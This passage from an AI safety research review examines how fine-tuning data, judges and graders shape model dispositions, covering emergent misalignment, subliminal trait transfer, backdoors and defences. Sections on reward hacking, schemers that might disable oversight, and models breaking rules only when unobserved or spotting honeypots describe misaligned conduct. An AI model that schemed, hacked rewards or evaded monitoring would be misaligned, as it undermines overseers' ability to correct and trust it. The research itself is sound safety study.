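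Training on harmless data can also make a model behave worse. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to a set of attack-style prompts. The rate was 40.8% before any extra training. It rose to 41.9% after training on harmless instructions that included some discussion of safety, 44.9% after harmless instructions with no safety content, 45.4% after insecure code and 47.9% after secure code. The increases are small, but secure code raised the rate at least as much as insecure code did. This looks like erosion of the earlier safety training. As with the honest solutions that increased cheating, training on good outputs made the model behave worse.

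### Forecasts from the training data

A developer who wants to use generalisation deliberately needs some idea of what a dataset will do before training on it. One candidate tool is the persona vector, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues, including Evans, introduced in 2025. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, explain how to build one for the trait "evil". The model answers a set of questions twice, once with a system prompt that tells it to be evil and once with a prompt that tells it to be helpful. A judge model keeps only the questions on which both prompts worked. The vector at layer $l$ is then the average difference in activations over the $N$ remaining questions:

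$$e^l=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big[h_+^l(q_i)-h_-^l(q_i)\big].$$

Before training, the developer can run the model over the dataset's answers and measure how far their activations lie along $e^l$, compared with the model's own answers to the same prompts. A large positive difference suggests that training will push the model towards the trait. The developer has to name the trait first, because the recipe starts by prompting the model for it. Evans described the vector to Qureshi as something like a dial, which lets researchers control a behaviour but doesn't explain everything the model associates with evil.

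Wang and colleagues' forecast requires test questions about the trait but no vector for it. Before training, they run the model on the training examples and average its last-token activations across the examples. They then add a multiple $\alpha$ of this average to the model's activations while it answers the test questions. If the answers shift towards pandas, they predict that training will cause the same shift.

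They tried this on four datasets that cause a preference through subliminal learning. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in the examples. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each target.

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
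| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The method predicted the right direction for three of the four targets, but it was useless for estimating the size of the Reagan effect and badly wrong about New York, where it forecast a rate of 83%. Part of the New York error arose because the method doesn't model the effect of training on ordinary control data, which cut the rate to 0.8%. The biased data left the rate slightly higher than that.

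The results are also optimistic because Wang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best one. A developer who doesn't yet know the outcome can't choose $\alpha$ that way. The direction is more robust. For Reagan, $\alpha=1$ raised the rate from 9.4% to 15.6% with only four training examples, and 256 examples gave a similar result. At $\alpha=3$ the model began to produce repetitive nonsense. Every example in these datasets came from the biased source, and the researchers expect mixed data to be harder.

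On the attack-style prompts, the method correctly predicted that all four datasets would make Qwen3-14B less safe, but a rule that any further training weakens safety would have made the same correct predictions. The method also ranked the datasets incorrectly. Its highest forecast, 52.1%, was for the harmless instructions without safety content, but secure code reduced safety the most.

A short trial run is a serious alternative to all such forecasts. The panda forecast took about seven and a half minutes on one graphics processor, and the training it was meant to replace took 42 minutes. For a dataset of this size, a developer could train a copy of the model and test it with the same questions. The time saved by forecasting matters more for large models, or when a developer has to screen hundreds of datasets.

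### Checking a judge in advance

When the training signal comes from a judge, there may be no dataset to inspect. Kim and Choi propose examining the judge and the student together before training. The student writes one pool of sample answers, which the developer uses to measure emission and absorption, the first two of the four stages described earlier. The developer also measures how strongly the student already favours the trait or its opposite.

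Absorption was a useful guide in the earlier tests with rude, harsh and persuasive judges. The distance from indifference helped explain why, in one case, a preference passed to the student without changing its answers. Before training, the Llama student in that case was about 3.4 times as likely to describe itself as "neutral" as "persuasive", so a modest shift still left "neutral" much more likely.

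The forecasts are better for groups of runs than for single runs. Kim and Choi trained students with eight versions of a fine-tuned judge on each of six animal pairs. Across these 48 cases, absorption correlated with the eventual transfer at 0.65, accounting for about 42% of the variance. The outcome of a single run develops between steps 24 and 48 of the 80, after the student has changed too much for measurements taken at the start to predict it.

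Developers can predict transfer more easily than they can reduce it. Replacing a fine-tuned judge with another version changed the transfer roughly as absorption predicted. For judges that got their preference from a prompt, Kim and Choi compared the wordings with the highest and lowest absorption. Transfer was higher with the high-absorption wording in only 3 of 12 pairs, so choosing the low-absorption wording would usually not have reduced it.

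The check also requires a list of dispositions, each with an opposite. The developer tests the judge by adding each one to the judge's prompt. This shows which dispositions would pass to the student if the judge had them, but not which ones the judge has.

### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Egan and colleagues try to remove the need for a list. Their method, STIFLE, assumes that a teacher with a hidden trait writes it into everything it produces in much the same way, while the useful skills in its data vary from task to task. The developer has the teacher generate $m$ datasets for different tasks and trains a separate copy of the base model on each. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in the weights from dataset $j$, $\bar\Delta$ the average change, and $S$ the covariance matrix of the changes. The estimate of the trait's direction is

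$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}.$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks the average change along directions where the datasets disagree. Suppose there are four datasets and only two directions, one for the trait and one for a skill. The changes are 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along the trait direction, and 2, 2, 10 and 10 along the skill direction. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so it points mostly along the skill direction. The variances are 0.01 for the trait and 16 for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and about 0.4 for the skill, so the resulting estimate points almost entirely along the trait direction.

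Egan and colleagues tested this on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, using ten tasks that included lists of names, chemical elements and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine tasks, then edited the model trained on the tenth by subtracting $\alpha$ times its change along $\hat u$. In every case they report, some $\alpha$ up to 1 removed the preference and preserved the model's performance on the task, so the direction carried over to a dataset not used to estimate it.

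To learn what the trait was, they raised $\alpha$ much further. Between about 5 and 8, the model mentioned its teacher's favourite animal even when asked unrelated questions, such as the capital of France. This gives the developer a readable clue without a list of candidate traits. The result is slightly odd because a value above 1 reverses the change along $\hat u$ instead of enlarging it, yet the animal reappeared. The model also named it when asked for its least favourite animal. So the direction may identify the subject of a preference better than the attitude, much as the love and hate prompts did for judges.

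STIFLE can screen a teacher but can't forecast the effect of a single dataset, because it needs several varied datasets from the same source and a training run on each. It also returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, so someone still has to interpret the result.

The main weakness is the assumption of consistency. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait which passes erratically is less of a threat because the student won't show it reliably. That seems too optimistic, since in the case of the poisoned seafood recipes the model was safe on most subjects and dangerous on one. They do list conditional traits as future work. They also assume that the trait doesn't help with the tasks. This holds for a fondness for owls, but it would fail for a habit of gaming tests if several of the tasks were programming problems with weak tests. The datasets that taught the most about passing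 tests would then also carry the most of the habit.

### Defences during training

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can't always inspect the data or guess what trait it might instil. Kaczér and colleagues compared defences that such a company could build into training. They used four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, containing bad code and bad legal, medical and security advice. A good defence had to prevent the broad misalignment, keep answers coherent and still let the model learn ordinary tasks. Ideally, customers could also still teach the model the narrow behaviour in their data. The table gives the overall verdict on each method and what it needs in advance.

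| Method | Prevents broad misalignment | Learns ordinary tasks | Learns the narrow behaviour | Stays coherent | Needs in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for leaving the original model | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | A trusted original |
| Steering with a persona vector | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | The trait's name |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | A description of the bad behaviour |
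| Mixing in random good examples | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Good examples |
| Mixing in selected good examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good examples and several misaligned models |

The penalty in the first row resembles the one described earlier that forces a narrow solution, but Kaczér and colleagues calculate theirs on the training data itself, whereas the earlier one used unrelated prompts. Their version therefore hinders the model from learning the behaviour that the customer wants to teach. It also did badly on a synthetic arithmetic task that required answers unlike the original model's. Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that the misalignment returned after a little more training without the penalty.

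Steering with a persona vector works like inoculation prompting, but it changes the model's activations instead of its prompt. The developer adds the "evil" vector during training, so the weights don't have to move in that direction to fit the bad answers, and removes it before deployment. In SFT this prevented broad misalignment very well. In RL it could stop the model from learning the task at all, perhaps because the model has to write its own answers while the vector is distorting them.

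The most successful method chooses good examples that a misaligned model would be unlikely to write. For each candidate answer, Kaczér and colleagues compute the average loss per token under an aligned model, $L_{\text{good}}$, and under several deliberately misaligned models, $L_{\text{bad}}$. They rank the answers by

$$s=\frac{L_{\text{bad}}-L_{\text{good}}}{L_{\text{good}}+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops answers with unusually low losses from dominating. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, an answer with losses of 1.2 and 0.8 scores 0.5, while one with losses of 0.9 and 0.8 scores about 0.13. The first is more useful because a misaligned character would find it harder to produce. In the terms of Bayes' rule, it is stronger evidence against that character.

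At first, many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse harmful requests. Training on these made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers removed refusals from the list. They also trained the misaligned models on different data from the dataset they were defending against. A developer can therefore use the method without seeing the customer's data, but the method assumes that different kinds of emergent misalignment are similar enough for the defence to carry over.

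This is a modest example of using generalisation on purpose, because the added examples concern harmless requests but still limit what the bad ones teach. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, however, mixing in good data from general conversation left misalignment that reappeared when a prompt resembled the insecure code. Selected examples may do better, since they are chosen to rule out a misaligned character. To test this, researchers could train a model on the insecure code mixed with the selected examples, then ask the standard questions with and without an instruction to answer as a Python string.

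## Do these results support grading outputs as a way to shape motivations?

A developer who wants to shape a model's dispositions can change the outputs it trains on, the grades they get, the prompts that come before them, the model that training starts from, and the teacher or judge that supplies the data or scores. Write the disposition that training produces as

$$D = F(Y,\,G,\,C,\,\theta_0,\,S),$$

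where $Y$ is the outputs, $G$ the grades, $C$ the context in which the outputs appear, $\theta_0$ the starting weights and $S$ the source of the data or scores. (The learning rate, the length of training and the random seed matter too.) The hope that developers can choose motivations by choosing grades is a hope about how $D$ depends on $G$. The table shows which inputs each experiment held fixed and which it changed.

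| Experiment | Held fixed | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, with or without a request for it | Outputs, starting weights | Context | A request nearly removed broad misalignment on standard questions |
| Inoculation prompting in SFT | Outputs, starting weights | Context | The unwanted trait spread much less |
| Honest solutions, hacking instruction kept or deleted | Outputs, starting weights | Context | Hacking fell with the instruction and rose without it |
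| Permission to hack in Anthropic's RL | Grader, starting weights | Context | Misalignment fell by 75% to 90% |
| OpenAI's weak and strict graders | Tasks, starting weights | Grades, and so later outputs | The weak grader increased cheating and some deception |
| Reversed labels (Magistrali and colleagues) | Outputs, context, starting weights | Grades | The effect reversed for cats and lions |
| Masked random numbers (Long and Paulo) | Outputs, context, starting weights | Which numbers counted in training | The favourite animal changed |
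| Same text, different teacher (Askin and colleagues) | Outputs, context, starting weights | Source of the scores | Misalignment followed the teacher |
| Same teacher, different text (Askin and colleagues) | Source of the scores, starting weights | Outputs | The amount of misalignment changed more than its pattern |
| Judges with different favourites (Kim and Choi) | Prompts, reward formula, starting weights | Source of the scores | Small shifts in 17 of 46 combinations |
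| Numbers from another base model (Blank and colleagues) | Trait, kind of data | Whether student and teacher share a base model | No transfer |

SFT gives every target output the same weight, so the SFT experiments that changed only the context also held the grades fixed. In the last experiment, Qwen students trained on numbers from OLMo teachers that loved cats, dogs or tigers. They named those animals in 1.2%, 5.2% and 2.6% of their answers, compared with 2.0%, 10.1% and 8.4% for the untrained model.

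Unlike the other four inputs, the source $S$ affects the disposition only indirectly, by changing $Y$ and $G$. A training run uses tokens, prompts and the weights on each gradient, but no information about who supplied them. Two teachers that gave exactly the same outputs and probabilities would therefore produce the same student, apart from chance. The source looks like a separate influence because researchers usually match only what the outputs display, such as lists of numbers in the right format, and two sources can still differ in details that no reader would notice.

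### What control would require

A developer controls a disposition through training, rather than just affecting it, if they can choose the direction of the change, limit its extent and verify the result. Choosing the direction means knowing before training whether a set-up will make the model, for example, more or less honest. Limiting the extent means getting roughly the intended amount of change without large changes in other dispositions. Verifying the result requires a test that the model would fail if the change had not happened, or had happened only in the situations the test covers.

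The best evidence is for direction, meaning that a developer can choose a disposition in advance and produce it through the choice of training comparisons. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports on a method called Logit-Linear Selection, which picks pairs of answers from an existing preference dataset so that DPO on them will produce a chosen behaviour, even though the pairs look unrelated to it. Researchers selected pairs for flattery and for misalignment, then trained the teacher model and four unrelated models on them. The intended trait increased in all five, compared both with the original model and with training on randomly chosen pairs.

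Other methods control the direction of change less reliably. Students of rude judges sometimes became more polite than students of polite judges, and in Zhao and Zhong's experiments, some other trait usually increased more than the teacher's own trait did. Training on secure code also made one model less safe.

Developers have less control over how much training changes beyond the graded outputs. Stopping training early kept the damage from insecure code narrow, but it didn't work for bad medical advice. In Kim and Choi's runs, the change in a student's taste in animals under either judge had a standard deviation 1.4 to 8.5 times as large as the effect of the judge's trait. Most of that change was therefore a side effect of learning to write high-scoring lists.

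Verification is the weakest part, because conditional misalignment passes ordinary tests and even a failed test can be hard to interpret. Domingues and colleagues point out that a single safety score taken after training mixes bad behaviour the model already had, bad behaviour on the trained subject, and real spread to new subjects. Tools for examining a model's internals might help. Evans told Qureshi about his group's activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary words. They can recover information that a model is hiding, but they also make up explanations. Evans thinks they might detect that a hidden trigger has become active, but he is less optimistic about finding a dormant one.

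Some motives are also too dangerous to test directly. If a model would seize power only when it had a real chance of succeeding, the developer can't safely give it that chance, and a convincing simulation becomes harder to build as models get better at recognising tests.

### Small changes with broad effects

An optimist could argue from these results that choosing outputs carefully is a powerful way to shape what a model is like. A few thousand outputs, and in one case ninety, can change how a model behaves on subjects those outputs never mention. The effect appears in many models and with many kinds of data. On this view, whatever lets a bad trait spread from a narrow set of outputs should let a good one spread too.

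The claim about size is well supported, but the claim about reliability is weaker. Insecure code reliably misaligned few of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. They reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the datasets. When they controlled for differences in answer length, the rapid recovery reported in earlier studies largely disappeared.

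That finding casts some doubt on the claim that good traits spread as easily as bad ones, because most of the evidence for that claim comes from recovery after misalignment. Askin and colleagues wrote a good and a bad answer to each prompt, so the two sets of answers covered the same subjects but may have differed in length. If short, careful answers make a model score better on tests of alignment, some of the apparent recovery could be a change of style. Length seems unlikely to explain a model adopting Hitler's identity, though, so this criticism affects the evidence that good traits spread more than the evidence that bad ones do.

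The best reply to the encouraging argument is that outputs can have powerful effects on a model without giving developers control over it. If ninety answers can change a model's character, ninety unnoticed mistakes in a dataset of thousands might change it too. Greater sensitivity therefore hurts developers unless they can predict an example's effect, in which case it helps them. Logit-Linear Selection suggests that such prediction is possible for some traits. But the method starts from a behaviour that the developer can name, and making that behaviour more common doesn't show what else has changed.

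### Equal grades with different results

The opposing argument is that if grades determined motivations, two training runs with the same outputs and the same grades would produce the same motivations. Inoculation and the experiment with honest solutions produced different dispositions from the same answers, so grades don't determine what a model is like. This conclusion extends to motivations only if the models differ in what they are trying to achieve. The experiments on insecure code and harmless reward hacks don't establish that, because they mostly measured answers.

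A defender of training on outputs can reasonably reply that developers control more than the grades. They also write the prompts and choose the starting model and the judge. Inoculation works because developers use the context to get a result that the grades leave open. The argument refutes the simple idea that rewarding the right behaviour is enough, but a developer might still control motivations by designing the whole set-up.

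That reply depends on knowing the inputs well enough. A developer has every number in $\theta_0$ but doesn't know which characters and associations those numbers encode. Zhang and colleagues' predictions from the original model's activations suggest that some of this information can be found, but making the predictions required models that had already become misaligned.

Three accounts of how training shapes motives disagree about what fills the gap that grades leave.

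Alex Turner, who wrote *Reward is not the optimization target* in 2022, thinks reward strengthens certain computations rather than specifying what the system should want. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, which is also the only red object around. Agents that want reward, the goal or red things would all score equally well, so selecting for high scores doesn't favour the ones that want reward. Turner concludes that developers should try to build good patterns of thought instead of looking for an objective that would be safe to maximise. On this view, grading does shape motives, but the grade doesn't describe the motive it produces. *Shard Theory* presents a similar research programme, which aims to explain how an agent's history of reinforcement leads to its values.

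Turner later limited the essay to policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, that don't plan with a learned model of the world. But Turner also wrote that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way the essay had not analysed, and every language-model experiment in the table starts from one. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that reward *is* what a broad range of RL algorithms optimise. Anthropic's reward-hacking model wrote that it wanted reward, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because Turner expected some agents to value reward weakly alongside other things, and a model can write such a sentence without acting on it.

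Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, whose behavioral selection essay appeared in the first section, put more weight on which motives would score well. The follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of model with such motives. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or wants to be kept by training. A schemer has some other long-term goal and scores well to gain influence later. A kludge has several narrower aims that happened to score well in training, such as making tests pass or pleasing the user. All three would hack the same tests. After release, a capable schemer might try to disable oversight, while a kludge would be unlikely to pursue a strategy so unlike anything in its training.

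On this view, grading narrows the candidate motivations but provides no way to distinguish between those that score equally well. The follow-up also acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection, which "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations". If systems with lasting memory can reconsider their aims while in use, a developer who verified a system's motives at the end of training would have to keep checking them.

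### Graders that see only behaviour

Steve Byrnes (2025) goes further than the other two, arguing in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that any reward based only on visible behaviour will eventually lead a sufficiently capable system to pretend to cooperate. He reasons that punishing a system for stealing gives it the same training signal as punishing it for getting caught.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a model has 100 chances to break a rule during training, and its overseers would notice a violation in 90 of those cases. An unnoticed violation gains 1 point and a noticed one loses 5. A model that always obeys scores 0, one that always breaks the rule scores −440, and one that breaks it only when nobody will notice scores 10. This grading strongly discourages breaking the rule every time, but still rewards selective rule-breaking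 slightly more than obedience.

A model that breaks rules only when it judges that it is unobserved loses 5 points each time it is wrong, so this policy raises its score only if it makes fewer than two such mistakes in 90. Developers can cause these mistakes with honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. Byrnes supports using honeypots as a check but doubts they would change the system's motivations. A prisoner caught and punished for several escape attempts learns which attempts fail, but will still leave if a riot opens the gates. Byrnes also expects very capable systems to tell honeypots from real opportunities.

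Byrnes disputes the objection that training should prefer "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody is looking". He replies that RL systems already learn exceptions when these increase reward, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. Simplicity might decide between two policies that earn equal reward, but here the selective policy earns more.

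A more serious difficulty is that the model may never try the selective policy, and GRPO can't reward something that never appears in the samples. Byrnes assumes that a system must sometimes break rules to learn to follow them, but a language model can pick up rule-following from pretraining text. Byrnes makes a related exception for current training on human preferences, because most of a language model's abilities come from pretraining and developers limit how far this stage of RL can move the weights. The exception is weaker for RL on tasks with checkable answers, where Byrnes notes that models already lie and cheat. More of that training could dilute the good conduct learned from text.

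The experiments on reward hacking fit part of this account. Weak graders made models cheat more, and some of the models that cheated also deceived in other settings. But the OpenAI and open-model results show more crude misconduct than careful concealment. They support the claim that imperfect grades reward bad behaviour, but they don't show whether a model would learn to want to misbehave when unobserved.

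### Artificial data, small models and habits

A sceptic could accept everything so far and still doubt that it matters for the largest models. The experiments use unusually pure training sets, whereas real developers don't fine-tune on thousands of pieces of bad advice. The transfer of traits through a judge's scores has been tested in models with fewer than two billion parameters. Most measurements are of what models say in reply to a question. If frontier training differs on all these points, we can learn little about it from these experiments.

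However, larger models seem more prone to emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code affected them more severely (a correlation of 0.67), and the effect first appeared in GPT-4o, which was a widely used product. There is no comparable evidence for judges. Kim and Choi found no significant transfer when they tried larger judges, and they did not train larger students.

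Subliminal learning can also pass on more than a habit of naming an animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students learned to count letters from data unrelated to counting, with accuracy of up to 59.8%. A steering vector raised accuracy only from 27.3% to 48.8%, and no system prompt the researchers found worked as well as the training. The researchers also passed on a backdoor, a behaviour that a particular cue sets off. Students trained only on numbers tried to hack a game in 58.3% of episodes. A skill or a triggered behaviour isn't a motivation, but these results make it harder to dismiss subliminal learning as a quirk in one-word answers.

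The reply about artificial data rests mainly on Anthropic's experiment, which used real programming environments and ended with sabotage in a working codebase. Askin and colleagues also cite a result from production reward-hacking pipelines, where filtering out the episodes with reward hacking did not remove the misalignment in models trained on the rest. This is close to ordinary practice, because developers train new models on the filtered outputs of old ones.

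The sceptic is right that broad effects are rare in ordinary training. Open-model versions of Anthropic's experiment gave weaker and less consistent results, and one with varied environments and no hints found almost no wider misalignment. Everything in the table is compatible with a low rate. But the sceptic can't easily claim that broad effects occur only with toy data, unless Anthropic's results turn out to depend on something special about its model.

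### From imitation to grading

Most of the evidence comes from SFT, but it partly applies to grading in general. When an RL update makes an output more likely, its effect on the weights is the SFT step multiplied by the advantage. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds the same local structure in the gradients of reward-based methods and the main forms of distillation, although the signal comes from the chance of success in the former and the teacher's probabilities in the latter. *USA* (2026) cites an analysis that treats on-policy distillation as RL in which the teacher implicitly rewards each token. So when a misaligned teacher scores a student's own answers and the student becomes misaligned, that counts as evidence about grading.

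The inference fails when extended from one training step to a whole run. An SFT dataset can contain 6,000 pieces of insecure code because somebody put them there. If a well-behaved model hides a security hole in one answer out of 10,000, it would produce about two in an RL run of 20,480 answers, the number of lists a student wrote over a full run in Kim and Choi's experiments. Training would build on those two only if the grader rewarded them. Results from training a model to imitate bad answers therefore don't show how often grading will produce the same change.

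OpenAI's comparison of weak and strict graders directly shows that grading can alter dispositions nobody graded, and Kim and Choi show a small version of this with one score per answer. This modest claim therefore doesn't depend on the SFT results. Stronger claims, such as that a narrow fault usually spreads widely or that a few examples are enough, rest mostly on SFT results and remain much less certain for RL.

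### What "not displayed" leaves open

In subliminal learning, the student learns its preference for owls from the outputs, even though no reader can find any sign of owls in the numbers. Whether an output displays a trait depends on who inspects it and with what tools. The student's gradients respond to patterns that neither a person nor a keyword filter would notice.

The experiments that masked divergence tokens or shuffled the numbers give good evidence that the outputs carried the trait. Better inspection can sometimes reveal such hidden traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* searches for a prompt that would explain the training data, then asks a language model to read that prompt and guess how training will change the model. The method recovered traits from the preference pairs that had looked unrelated to them.

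The model with the trait can influence another model through probabilities or scores alone, without writing any of the text, as in Askin and colleagues' mathematics experiment and Kim and Choi's work on judges. Every channel in the table works through outputs, the context around them, or the scores attached to them. The results show that outputs and grades transmit more than whoever produced them intended, but none shows developers shaping motivations by a route that bypasses outputs and their grades.

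Another approach would use information from inside the model. Steering with a persona vector during training partly does this, because it changes the activations directly, but the loss still comes from matching target outputs. Byrnes wants reward functions that depend on what a system is thinking as well as what it does, and argues in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that human social instincts already work this way. A person who realises that a remark an hour ago was a compliment feels rewarded at that moment, although nothing in the outside world has changed. Such a reward could in principle penalise an intention to deceive before the system acted on it.

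Rewards based on a model's thoughts would also have errors. If the tool that reads those thoughts misses some deceptive ones, training could favour them, much as behavioural grades favour violations that nobody notices. Byrnes acknowledges that he has not explained in detail how the argument about scheming would fail for such rewards. Curiosity rewards already depend on a system's internal state, and Byrnes thinks they make alignment harder.

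*Reward Function Design* describes a trade-off that applies to either kind of reward. Training that fits a system's desires closely to the reward also fits them to the reward's mistakes. Stopping training sooner avoids some of this, but leaves the desires dependent on the order in which the system learned things. Byrnes thinks that stopping all updates at a chosen time is too crude for the advanced systems he has in mind. Stopping early did work for models trained on insecure code, but Schreiber and Goldstein already knew which side effect to look for.
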